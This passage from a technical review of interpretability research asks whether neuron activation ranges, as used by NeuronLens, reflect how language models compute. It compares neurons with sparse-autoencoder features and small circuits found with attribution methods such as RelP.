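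Separation between activation distributions therefore helps predict steering, even if it isn't visible in any single neuron. Suppose a model has 100 coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1 for both groups. If the averages differ by 0.5 in every coordinate, the ratio is $25/200 = 0.125$. If they differ by 5 in one coordinate and not at all in the others, the ratio is also 0.125. By this measure, the model should be equally easy to steer with a vector in both cases, although only the second case has a neuron with clearly separate bands.

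## Does the model itself use the ranges?

Haider and colleagues treat their erasure experiments as a causal test, but the results don't establish that the model itself uses the ranges. Zeroing the sports ranges of many neurons makes a model fail on sports news and does less harm to other topics, so they conclude that the ranges encode concepts. The same result is possible if the ranges only let an observer tell, in many cases, what a text is about from a neuron's activation. For a range to be a faithful description of the neuron, later parts of the model would have to respond differently to activations inside the range than to activations outside it. There is little other evidence that they do so for single hidden-state coordinates.

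### What a linear map can pick out

In the earlier example, a hidden-state coordinate is between −4 and −1 on science news, between 0 and 2 on business news, and between 3 and 5 on sports news. If the next step is a linear map, it multiplies the activation $h$ by a weight and adds the result to the contributions of the other coordinates. The result can only rise steadily with $h$, fall steadily or stay at zero. It can't be high between 0 and 2 and low on both sides, so no linear map can detect the business range.

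A nonlinear function can, and three ReLUs are enough:

$$b(h) = \text{ReLU}(h) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h-1) + \text{ReLU}(h-2)$$

The result is 0 for negative activations, rises to 1 at $h = 1$, falls back to 0 at $h = 2$ and stays there. At $h = 4$, for instance, it is 4 − 6 + 2 = 0. If a later part of the model computed something like this and used it to raise the score for "business", the model would be using the range.

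However, a model can also give a different answer in each range without detecting any of them, because it picks the topic with the highest score. Suppose that, with all other coordinates held fixed, the scores are

$$z_{\text{science}} = -h - 0.5, \qquad z_{\text{business}} = 0, \qquad z_{\text{sports}} = h - 2.5$$

Science has the highest score when this coordinate is below −0.5, sports when it is above 2.5, and business in between. Plotted against the coordinate, each score is a straight line, and the line for business is flat.

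Bell curves make this kind of readout especially likely to be enough. If the activations for each topic $c$ are normally distributed with mean $\mu_c$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and all topics are equally common, then

$$P(c \mid h) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\mu_c}{\sigma^2}\,h - \frac{\mu_c^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is linear in $h$, so a linear map, followed by the usual conversion of scores into probabilities, can extract all the information the coordinate contains about the topic. If the spreads differ, a squared term appears and the linear map loses some information. But bell curves with different means, the pattern behind NeuronLens, are not a general reason to expect range detectors in later layers.

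The two accounts make different predictions for unusual activations. At $h = 9$, the linear scores favour sports even more than at $h = 4$, whereas a detector for the range from 3 to 5 would give sports no support.

### What comes after the edited layer

Haider and colleagues edit the residual stream at what they call the penultimate layer. If this means the output of the second-to-last transformer layer, the edited stream still passes through the last layer's attention and MLP blocks, a normalisation step and the linear map that produces the logits.

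The remaining MLP block could in principle detect ranges. In the GPT-2 model used, this block has 3,072 neurons, and each takes a weighted sum of all 768 coordinates as input. Building $b(h)$ for one coordinate would require three neurons that ignore nearly all the other coordinates. Doing this for every coordinate, for a single topic, would take up 2,304 of the 3,072 neurons. These neurons seem more likely to respond to combinations of coordinates.

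Each of Llama's MLP neurons multiplies two factors, so a single neuron could come close to detecting a range. For example, $\text{Swish}(h)\,(2-h)$ is positive only when $h$ is between 0 and 2. But it falls to about −8 at $h = 4$, so it works more as a strong signal against sports than as a clean detector of business.

When Haider and colleagues edited layer 12 of GPT-2, its last layer, only the normalisation and the linear map came after the edit. Normalisation rescales the whole vector, so it can't single out a range of one coordinate unless that coordinate accounts for most of the vector's length. In this layer, neuron masking did almost as well as range masking.

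However, when Fereidouni and colleagues edited the last layer of two other models, range masking raised perplexity far less than neuron masking did. Almost nothing later in the model could have detected ranges in single coordinates, so the smaller increase must have another cause.

### How an edit can be selective anyway

A single range gate, the check that determines whether to zero an activation, is a weak classifier of a text's topic. Suppose the mean activations for sports and business texts are one standard deviation apart in every coordinate. If each gate's range extends 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the sports mean, the gate zeroes the activation on 98.8% of sports texts and 93% of business texts.

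Hundreds of gates together give much more information about a text's topic. With 384 independent gates, a typical sports text would have 379 coordinates zeroed, give or take 2, and a typical business text 357, give or take 5, so we could identify the topic of nearly every text by counting the zeros. Real coordinates vary together, so the separation would be smaller, but the edit would still change sports texts more than business texts. This follows from the different averages alone and would happen even if every later step were linear.

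Nor does an edit that changes the output exactly as predicted have to act through the mechanism that the model normally uses. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" of this kind, which we can see in a network with three hidden units that simply outputs its input $x$:

| Hidden unit | Value | Weight on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First | $x$ | 0 |
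| Second | 0 | 2 |
| Third | $x$ | 1 |

Normally, only the third unit contributes to the output. Suppose we guess that the network stores $x$ along a direction that mixes the first two units equally. To test this, we run the network on 3 and replace the part of its hidden vector along that direction with the part from a run on 7. This adds 2 to each of the first two units, which gives the values 5, 2 and 3. The output is now 0 × 5 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 7, as it would be if our guess were right.

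*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) disputes that this is an illusion. If we rotate the axes, we can describe the same network as adding $x$ along the guessed direction and subtracting $x$ along another, so several causal descriptions fit it. But the more descriptions fit, the less we can learn from a successful edit about which one to prefer. The results of range masking are also hard to interpret, because zeroing hundreds of coordinates produces vectors that ordinary text rarely would, and the model may fail on them for reasons unrelated to how it normally recognises sport.

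### Controls that would help

Haider and colleagues don't report any of the four controls below, and no other group appears to have tried them on NeuronLens.

Researchers could apply a random rotation to the hidden-state vectors, run the whole NeuronLens procedure on the new coordinates, and rotate back. If the results were just as good, the ranges would not be evidence of anything special about the original neurons.

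Similar tests on image networks suggest what might happen. *Network Dissection* (2017) found that rotating the units of a layer in AlexNet reduced the number of visual concepts that matched single units, although the rotated layer could distinguish images equally well. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) adapted this test to compare layers with and without an activation function. In layers without one, rotation did not make the neurons of a modified ResNet-50 or ConvNeXt less interpretable. Hidden-state coordinates have no activation function either, so NeuronLens may work about as well after a rotation. One reason it might not is that the Adam optimizer produces extreme coordinates.

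If researchers assigned the topic labels at random, each false topic would be a mixture of all the real ones. Its ranges would contain nearly all activations on news texts, so range masking should no longer spare the other topics. But it might still raise perplexity less than neuron masking, because the ranges would still describe activations at the last token of a news prompt, and the activations at many tokens in ordinary text would fall outside them. Any perplexity benefit that remained after shuffling would not come from separating the topics.

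**Moving the ranges.** This test needs a narrower range than the usual one, which contains almost all of the target's activations and so can't be moved much. Suppose a coordinate has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 on sports news. Each of the three ranges below contains 68% of its activations on sports news.

| Range to zero | Average amount removed per sports text |
|---|---|
| Below 6.5 | 3.7 |
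| 5 to 7 | 4.1 |
| Above 5.5 | 4.5 |

If a linear readout gives the neuron a positive weight for sports, zeroing the top range should lower the sports score most, because it removes the most activation. If the model instead has a detector for activations around 6, zeroing the middle range should lower the score most.

Instead of checking each coordinate's range, researchers could train a linear probe on the whole vector and zero the selected coordinates only when the probe classifies the text as sport. This could be much more selective than NeuronLens. In Llama on DBPedia-14, range masking lowered accuracy on the other categories by 66 points. If a probe wrongly triggered neuron masking on 5% of texts from those categories, their accuracy would fall by only about 5 points. But this edit would not use ranges, so its success could not show that the model uses them.

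Researchers could test this more directly, without erasure, by moving one coordinate through its full range while holding the others fixed and plotting the score for each topic. A linear readout would give nearly straight lines, while a range detector would give a bump. The forum post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* reports something like a bump for one neuron in a language model. The neuron favoured words that continue an entity's name over generic words, but only within a narrow band of activation. The effect was about 0.1 to 0.15 logits, enough to raise the odds of one word over another by 11% to 16%. This is the right kind of measurement, but a small effect in one neuron is weak evidence for a general pattern.

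### Recurrent networks that store order as magnitude

Some networks use magnitude to keep pieces of information apart. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time, and its only memory is a single vector, called its state, which must therefore hold both the symbols and their order.

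The smallest networks gave each symbol a direction and each position a magnitude. For the sequence "b, d, a", a simplified version of the state would be

$$h = 1\,v_b + 0.1\,v_d + 0.01\,v_a$$

where $v_b$ is the direction for "b", and so on. The largest part determines the first output, "b". The network then receives "b" as its next input and uses it to remove that part from the state, which leaves "d" as the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, since the network peels off one layer at a time. It saves space. Separate directions for 30 symbols in nine positions would require 270 directions, but the onion needs only 30.

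To test the idea, the researchers tried to replace one symbol in the stored sequence by adding the difference between the new and old symbols' vectors, scaled by a learned factor for the position. They also tried two linear alternatives, one in which each position has its own subspace (set of directions) and one in which each pair of neighbouring symbols does. The table shows how often each edit produced the intended sequence.

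| Edit | State of 48 numbers | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Subspace per pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Magnitude per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

In the networks whose state had 64 numbers, standard linear and nonlinear probes could not recover the sequence from the state. A probe that decoded and removed one symbol at a time had 98% accuracy. The network used information that standard probes missed, whereas the usual worry is that probes find information the network doesn't use.

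The largest networks had a separate subspace for each position, yet the edit based on magnitude still worked 94% of the time. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit's scaling happened to imitate the way these networks store symbols. Someone who had tried only that edit could easily have concluded that the large networks relied on magnitude too.

Onion representations also differ from activation ranges because each coordinate of the state is a sum over all the stored symbols, so no fixed range means "second position". The researchers did not test transformers, and they point out that onions suit reading a sequence in order better than looking up arbitrary items. *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026), a later study of speech-sound sequences, proposes a "spiral" in which position depends on both a shrinking magnitude and a rotation. A control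 experiment confirmed that the rotation itself improved the description, so magnitude alone did not fully encode position in that case.

### Regions with different linear maps

A ReLU neuron uses two ranges, one on each side of zero. As long as no neuron in a ReLU network crosses zero, the whole network computes one linear map plus a constant. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2018) proves that all inputs that turn on exactly the same neurons form one convex region, called a polytope. The boundaries of these regions come from the network's weights and need not match the boundaries in NeuronLens, which come from labelled texts.

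Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, argue that polytopes could explain why a direction's meaning sometimes changes with its magnitude. Scaling up a vector can switch later neurons on or off and so change what the network does with it. For instance, when they scaled up an image network's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah. They also describe how several ReLUs can fold the space so that a class surrounded by another becomes separable. Detecting a middle range is the one-dimensional case of this.

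Their experiments partly supported this. Boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class, but only in a trained network. Black and colleagues also expected the predicted class to change where a scaled vector crossed many boundaries. Boundaries were indeed dense about halfway between the original vector and zero. But when they scaled vectors up, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries.

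Black and colleagues extracted 64 directions from the activations of one layer in GPT-2 small and found that most of those they examined had a single meaning. This suggests that some directions keep their meaning across many polytopes, and that describing directions may often be enough. They say they aren't sure that polytopes are worth the extra complexity.

### Basins between languages

The best evidence that language models treat separate regions differently comes from Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They take a hidden-state vector $x$ and move it around a circle of constant length:

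$$\gamma(\theta) = \lVert x \rVert \left(\hat{x}\cos\theta + u\sin\theta\right)$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the direction of $x$, $u$ is a direction at right angles to it, and $\theta$ is the angle. They run every point on the circle through several layers and measure how fast the output changes as the angle changes. Where the output changes slowly, the layers bring nearby vectors closer together relative to their surroundings. The researchers call such a region a basin. Peaks in speed mark the barriers between basins.

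In Llama, they found separate basins for English, Chinese and Greek. When they moved an English vector towards Chinese, the model's next token usually switched to Chinese script as the vector entered the Chinese basin. They used this finding to improve steering. The basic steering vector is the average hidden state on Chinese Wikipedia minus the average on English Wikipedia. Their adaptive method sets the steering strength for each token so that the steered vector lands at the slowest point of the new basin. The table shows how often the model's most likely next token was Chinese and how often it was clearly in another language. The remaining tokens were neutral, such as punctuation.

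| Strength | Wikipedia, Chinese / other | General web text, Chinese / other |
|---|---|---|
| Plain difference of averages | 59% / 17% | 59% / 19% |
| Best fixed strength | 68% / 11% | 75% / 8% |
| Adaptive | 69% / 11% | 78% / 7% |
| Best strength for each token | 79% / 4% | 82% / 4% |

The headline figures of 19% fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4% more Chinese ones are relative changes on general web text. In absolute terms, the improvements over the best fixed strength are 1.6 and 3.1 percentage points. Most of the gain over the plain difference comes from tuning a single fixed strength. A useful control would move every token to the Chinese average along the steering direction. This would also adapt the size of the shift to each token, but it would ignore the basins.

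These basins concern directions that mix thousands of coordinates, not single neurons. The circle also keeps the vector's length constant, so it tests only changes in direction. But one of the comparisons is relevant to single neurons. Finlayson and colleagues shuffled each coordinate's values independently between real hidden states, so every coordinate kept the same set of values but the combinations were new. The layers processed these vectors differently, and often shrank them where they would have lengthened real ones. A vector can therefore have an ordinary value in every coordinate and still be unusual for the model, and a list of single-neuron ranges could not show this.

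## How do neurons compare with learned features as units of explanation?

Because many neurons respond to several things, many researchers have stopped labelling neurons and instead label directions learned from the activations. These learned features can separate concepts that share a neuron. But in tests so far, small sets of MLP neurons do about as well as SAE features for tracing which parts of a model produce a particular answer, and using neurons doesn't require approximating the model. Much of the earlier evidence against neurons came from hidden-state coordinates or similar quantities, which are a weaker kind of unit.

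### The case for learned features

If a model uses superposition, labelling single neurons cannot separate all of its features. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) cite one ResNet-50 neuron that responds to both lipstick and wild boars, and another that responds to both hedge mazes and small terriers.

An SAE looks for the features directly. Solinsky and Pakhomov trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model whose vectors have 512 numbers. Their SAEs convert such a vector $h$ into 16,384 feature activations, keep the $k$ largest, set the others to zero, and rebuild the vector from what remains:

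$$z = \text{TopK}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training adjusts the matrices to make $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. Each column of $W_d$ is then the direction of one feature.

The researchers found features for plural nouns and for upcoming plural verbs. When they removed these features from the subject in prompts like "the men in the park", the model chose singular verbs. Removing features for singular nouns had less effect, which suggests that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the default. The label "grammatical number" would miss this difference. Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results. But some of the features on plural nouns had no effect on the verb, so learned features, like neurons, can carry information that the model doesn't use for the task.

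In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared neurons in AlexNet, an early image network, with directions chosen by a much older method, principal component analysis. The first principal component is the direction in which the activations vary most. Each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to those before it.

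In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variation in the activations, while the same share took 2,782 of the 4,096 neurons. It would take 3,277 if all neurons varied equally and independently, so the variation is spread widely across neurons. However, the neurons could not have matched the 80% with fewer than 42, because the top components by definition capture at least as much variation as any other set of directions of the same size.

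Dey and colleagues also removed directions one after another and measured how well the network still classified images. In most layers, removing the top components did more damage than removing the neurons that varied most. This shows that the components matter to the network, but the damage was greater partly because removing a component with a large variation takes more out of the activations.

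Their user study is more independent evidence. For each component or neuron, 22 participants saw two rows of images for points along its axis, one in the right order and one shuffled, and had to pick the row with a coherent transition. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer. However, the images shown were those whose activations were closest to each point, and moving along a neuron's axis changes only one of hundreds or thousands of coordinates. That may hardly affect which images are closest, even if the neuron has a clear meaning.

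AlexNet's neurons are much easier to interpret than arbitrary directions. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) found that rotating the fifth convolutional layer's representation, which replaces each neuron with a random mixture of neurons, cut the number of distinct visual concepts that matched single units by 80%. The number fell steadily as the rotation became larger. Neurons may be easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons but still harder than well-chosen ones, such as learned features.

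Principal components can't undo superposition, because there are never more of them than there are neurons. SAEs can have many more features than neurons, but this freedom causes other problems.

### Faults of sparse autoencoders

Neurons give a model's activations exactly, while an SAE only approximates them. The real activation vector is $h = \hat{h} + e$, where $\hat{h}$ is the SAE's reconstruction and $e$ is an error with no label. Even if an SAE captures 90% of the variance, the error is typically about a third as large as the activations' deviation from their mean, since $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$. Arora and colleagues point out that any explanation built from SAE features therefore needs error terms that nobody can interpret.

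The list of features also depends on the dictionary's size. A small SAE might have one feature for sport, while a larger one splits it into football, tennis and the Olympics. Researchers call this feature splitting, and it makes it hard to say how many concepts the model itself distinguishes.

In feature absorption, a specific feature takes over part of the role of a general one. Suppose an SAE has a feature for words that begin with "s" and another for the word "short". Both should be active on "short". But if the direction for "short" also includes the information that the word begins with "s", the SAE can represent the word with one active feature instead of two, and its training rewards using few features. The general feature is then inactive on "short", although the word fits its label. The label of the "days of the week" neuron had the same kind of error, since that neuron was not active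 on "Thursday".

Haider and colleagues add that SAEs can have dead, duplicate or missing features, and that the result is sensitive to the random starting values used in training. Neurons also depend on random starting values, which is why so few of them are universal. But that finding comes from comparing neurons across different models, whereas two SAEs can give different lists of features for the same model.

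Solinsky and Pakhomov, who rely on SAEs, say that whether an SAE has found the model's real units of meaning is "a matter of subjective human judgment". We can at least test whether a set of features or neurons accounts for a given behaviour.

### Small circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues ran this test for subject–verb agreement. They wanted to know how many units a circuit needs, and whether SAE features need fewer than neurons. Besides faithfulness, they measured completeness, which tests whether the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself is set to its average activations:

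$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(\overline{C})] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M)] - \mathbb{E}[m(\varnothing)]}$$

where $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit. Despite the name, a low value is good, and a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to make the model choose "are". A circuit with only one of them would have a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness would also be 1, because the other neuron would keep the behaviour going after we switched the circuit off.

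The test used Llama-3.1-8B and four types of sentence. The simplest had only a subject before the verb, such as "The parents", which needs "are". Others put another noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The secretaries near the cars" or "The athlete that the managers like". For each type, the researchers ranked units by attribution on 300 sentence pairs, built circuits of different sizes from the highest-ranked units, and tested them on 40 new pairs.

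Arora and colleagues repeated this for several kinds of unit. Earlier comparisons with SAEs had mostly taken "neurons" to be the coordinates of an MLP block's output, after its second matrix has mixed the activations. Arora and colleagues also tested the MLP neurons themselves, which sit in a privileged basis. Circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates for a similar result. The attributions of output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers, while those of MLP neurons were spread more evenly through the model and included more very large values. A few neurons may therefore have most of the effect, which would explain why a small circuit is enough.

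#### Better attributions

These first results used integrated gradients, averaging the slope over ten points between a neuron's activations on the original sentence and on its variant. This method is slow and can be inaccurate in deep models. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features with this method.

They then switched to RelP, which needs the slope at only one point. It replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear ones that give the same output on the current text:

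- Normalisation divides by a number that depends on the whole vector. RelP treats this number as a constant.
- Attention computes how strongly each token draws on the others. RelP treats these strengths as constants too.
- Swish multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1. RelP keeps the factor fixed. At an input of 1, the output is 0.73, so RelP uses a slope of 0.73 instead of the true slope of 0.93.

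Llama's MLP neurons also multiply two numbers. If these are 3 and 4, the activation is 12. Multiplying each number by its slope gives $3 \times 4 = 12$ for one and $4 \times 3 = 12$ for the other, a total of 24, which counts the activation twice. RelP therefore halves the slopes, so each number is credited with 6. Without this correction, attributions would double each time a path went through another MLP block.

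The attribution is the difference between the neuron's two activations, multiplied by the slope in this simplified model. The researchers used the simplified model only to choose the neurons, and tested the circuits on the original model.

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons, fewer than one in 2,000 of the model's total, gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. This is about the same as the number of SAE features needed. The neuron count may be slightly too high, since a neuron that matters at two tokens counts twice. SAE circuits could also include the SAE's error term when its attribution was high enough, so some of their performance could come from a component that has no interpretation.

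MLP neurons also gave much smaller circuits than output coordinates in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and came close to SAE features. Making the SAE larger had little effect. The result for Llama also held when the researchers ranked neurons from single sentences, without the variants. This matters because most real behaviours don't come with paired sentences.

These experiments show that researchers can find small circuits without SAEs, despite superposition. They don't show that each neuron has a single meaning, because faithfulness doesn't test that. The 200 neurons also don't produce agreement on their own. The test appears to leave the attention blocks running normally, and these have to carry information about the subject to the token before the verb. Agreement in short, artificial sentences is also one of the simplest behaviours a language model has.

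### From Dallas to Austin

To see what such circuits contain, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B for "the capital of the state containing Dallas". The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had already traced these steps in another model using cross-layer transcoders, which replace the MLP blocks with learned features.

RelP produced a circuit of 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 of them that had meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The groups match the categories that Lindsey and colleagues had found.

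The researchers then tested each group by multiplying its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

The researchers scaled the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group between 0 and 2 times its normal value on 50 such questions. In most of them, this alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no single neuron with the expected effect in their own tasks, so this is an important counterexample. The result also shows that the neuron's role isn't limited to the question about Dallas, though 50 questions with nearly the same wording are weak evidence of what it does elsewhere.

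The six groups are weaker evidence than the single neuron. The researchers already knew the earlier categories when they used descriptions to pick 23 of the 257 neurons, so some agreement was likely. They also chose the edit strength separately for each group. In a fairer test, the person sorting the neurons would not see the question, or the set would include neurons from unrelated circuits to check whether these also form plausible groups.

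Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons by hand from all their traced circuits. These neurons were active on every dataset and at many tokens, so they seemed uninformative about the task. Leaving them out may make the circuits easier to read, but the model may still depend on them.

Even a small circuit is hard for a person to understand. In the agreement test, the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of over 80%. Arora and colleagues say that complete circuits are still too large to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group neurons and describe the groups. The same would be true of an SAE circuit with as many units.

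### Accurate attributions with poor labels

The circuits also contain many neurons with high attributions and poor labels. Arora and colleagues gave Llama all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons that contribute when the sum ends in a particular digit. They scored neurons for each digit by AUROC, which here is the probability that a neuron's attribution is higher on a sum ending in that digit than on one that doesn't. For each of the ten digits, they found a neuron with a score of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

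The table compares some of these neurons with the automatic labels by Choi and colleagues, who described positive and negative activations separately. The last row is for the tens digit.

| Neuron | Contributes when the sum | AUROC | Automatic label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, 10677, negative | ends in 1 | 0.999 | The word "and" before lists |
| Layer 21, 7106, positive | ends in 6 | 0.981 | The word "and" in lists or combinations |
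| Layer 28, 10436, negative | ends in 7 | 0.990 | Years such as 2017 and 1797 |
| Layer 24, 8034, positive | has 6 as its tens digit | 0.882 | History related to Lyndon B. Johnson |

The label for neuron 10677 gives no reason to expect a role in arithmetic, yet the neuron's average attribution was about 60 times as high on sums ending in 1 as on other sums. The label about years comes closer to suggesting such a role, since both years end in 7. Johnson was president in the 1960s, so the last label may also reflect a response to the digit 6.

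The researchers searched many neurons, so some were likely to score high by luck. To check this, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by numbers other than 10. For 3, 7 and 9, every neuron scored between 0.4 and 0.6, close to chance. They found one strong neuron for division by 2 and one for division by 5, which makes sense because the last digit determines both remainders. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the neurons that track last digits.

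The automatic labels may still be correct. Neuron 10677 may well both be active on "and" in ordinary text and contribute to sums ending in 1 when the model does arithmetic. Someone auditing a model's arithmetic would probably dismiss the neuron if they read only its label, so they would need the attribution.

Sometimes a neuron has a better label than the automatic one. In sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", neuron 12056 in layer 19 had the highest attribution at the subject. Its automatic label for negative activations was "direct references to objects or concepts". When the researchers read the example texts, they saw plural subjects such as "they" and "The most common types", which fit the neuron's role much better. But because they knew they were looking for grammatical number, the new label needs to be tested on other texts.

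SAE features often get their labels from the same kind of automatic procedure, so they can have the same problem.

### A common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing interpretability methods on the same models and tasks. It covers four language models and four tasks: arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to".

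Part of the benchmark tests how well methods find circuits. It measures faithfulness at many circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and averages the distance from 1, so a perfect score is 0. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on Llama and got a score of 0.08, the same as the best existing method and far better than random selection (0.74). But this part of the benchmark uses whole attention heads and MLP blocks, so the result supports RelP but is not evidence about single neurons.

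The comparison between neurons and SAE features comes from another part, which tests whether a method can find where a model stores a variable. Suppose the variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. A researcher runs the model on one question where the first answer is correct and another where the last is correct. They then copy the features that supposedly hold the position from one run to the other. If they have found the right features, the model should switch to the answer in the other position, whatever that answer is.

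Mueller and colleagues found that SAE features did no better than neurons at locating a variable in the model. By neurons they mean hidden-state coordinates, which the architecture does not single out. This makes the result more disappointing for SAEs, since their features should improve on arbitrary axes. The best method was distributed alignment search, which uses examples of how the output should change to learn the directions that hold the variable. Well-chosen directions can therefore beat neurons, as Dey and colleagues argued, but the SAEs, which were trained without such examples, did not find them.

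This need not conflict with the agreement test, where SAE features gave far smaller circuits than MLP output coordinates, because the two tests measure different things. A circuit can be small even if each of its features mixes several variables, as long as few features matter for the task. Copying one variable without changing the others requires features that represent them separately.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with nonlinear functions did substantially better at finding variables in a follow-up competition. This could mean that models store some variables in a form that no set of directions captures. But a more flexible method can also learn to produce the right output in a way the model doesn't normally use, so success on this test needs the same caution as other successful edits.

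### Ranges within SAE features

If each SAE feature had a single meaning, there would seem to be little reason to divide its activations into ranges. Haider and colleagues tested this in an appendix on the 14 article categories of DBPedia, using two SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features. For each category, they chose a few features that were often active on its texts and set them to zero, either everywhere or only within the category's activation ranges. They measured the changes in accuracy in percentage points.

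| SAE | Features masked per category | Other categories, whole feature / range | Rise in perplexity, whole feature / range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 features | 81 | −16.9 / −14.0 | 9.5 / 1.0 |
| 65,000 features | 59 | −17.5 / −9.8 | 6.2 / 0.3 |

Both methods reportedly had a similar effect on the target category. Using ranges reduced the damage to other categories, especially with the larger SAE, and prevented most of the rise in perplexity. As with neurons, the benefit is clearest on ordinary text.

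The damage from masking whole features shows that they are not specific to one article category, but each could still have a single, clear meaning. All the texts come from short encyclopedia entries, so a feature that is often active on articles about companies might represent proper names or the opening words of a definition. Such a feature would be useful in every category and in ordinary text, so removing it would do widespread damage. Masking only features that are much more active on one category than on the others would show how much of the damage comes from these general features.

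The range results suggest that how strongly a feature activates matters. An SAE feature is inactive on most texts, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Range masking can therefore protect other texts only where the feature is active at a different strength than is usual for the target category. For a feature that represents proper names, that difference might just reflect how many names a text contains, in which case a single label with a note about strength would be enough.
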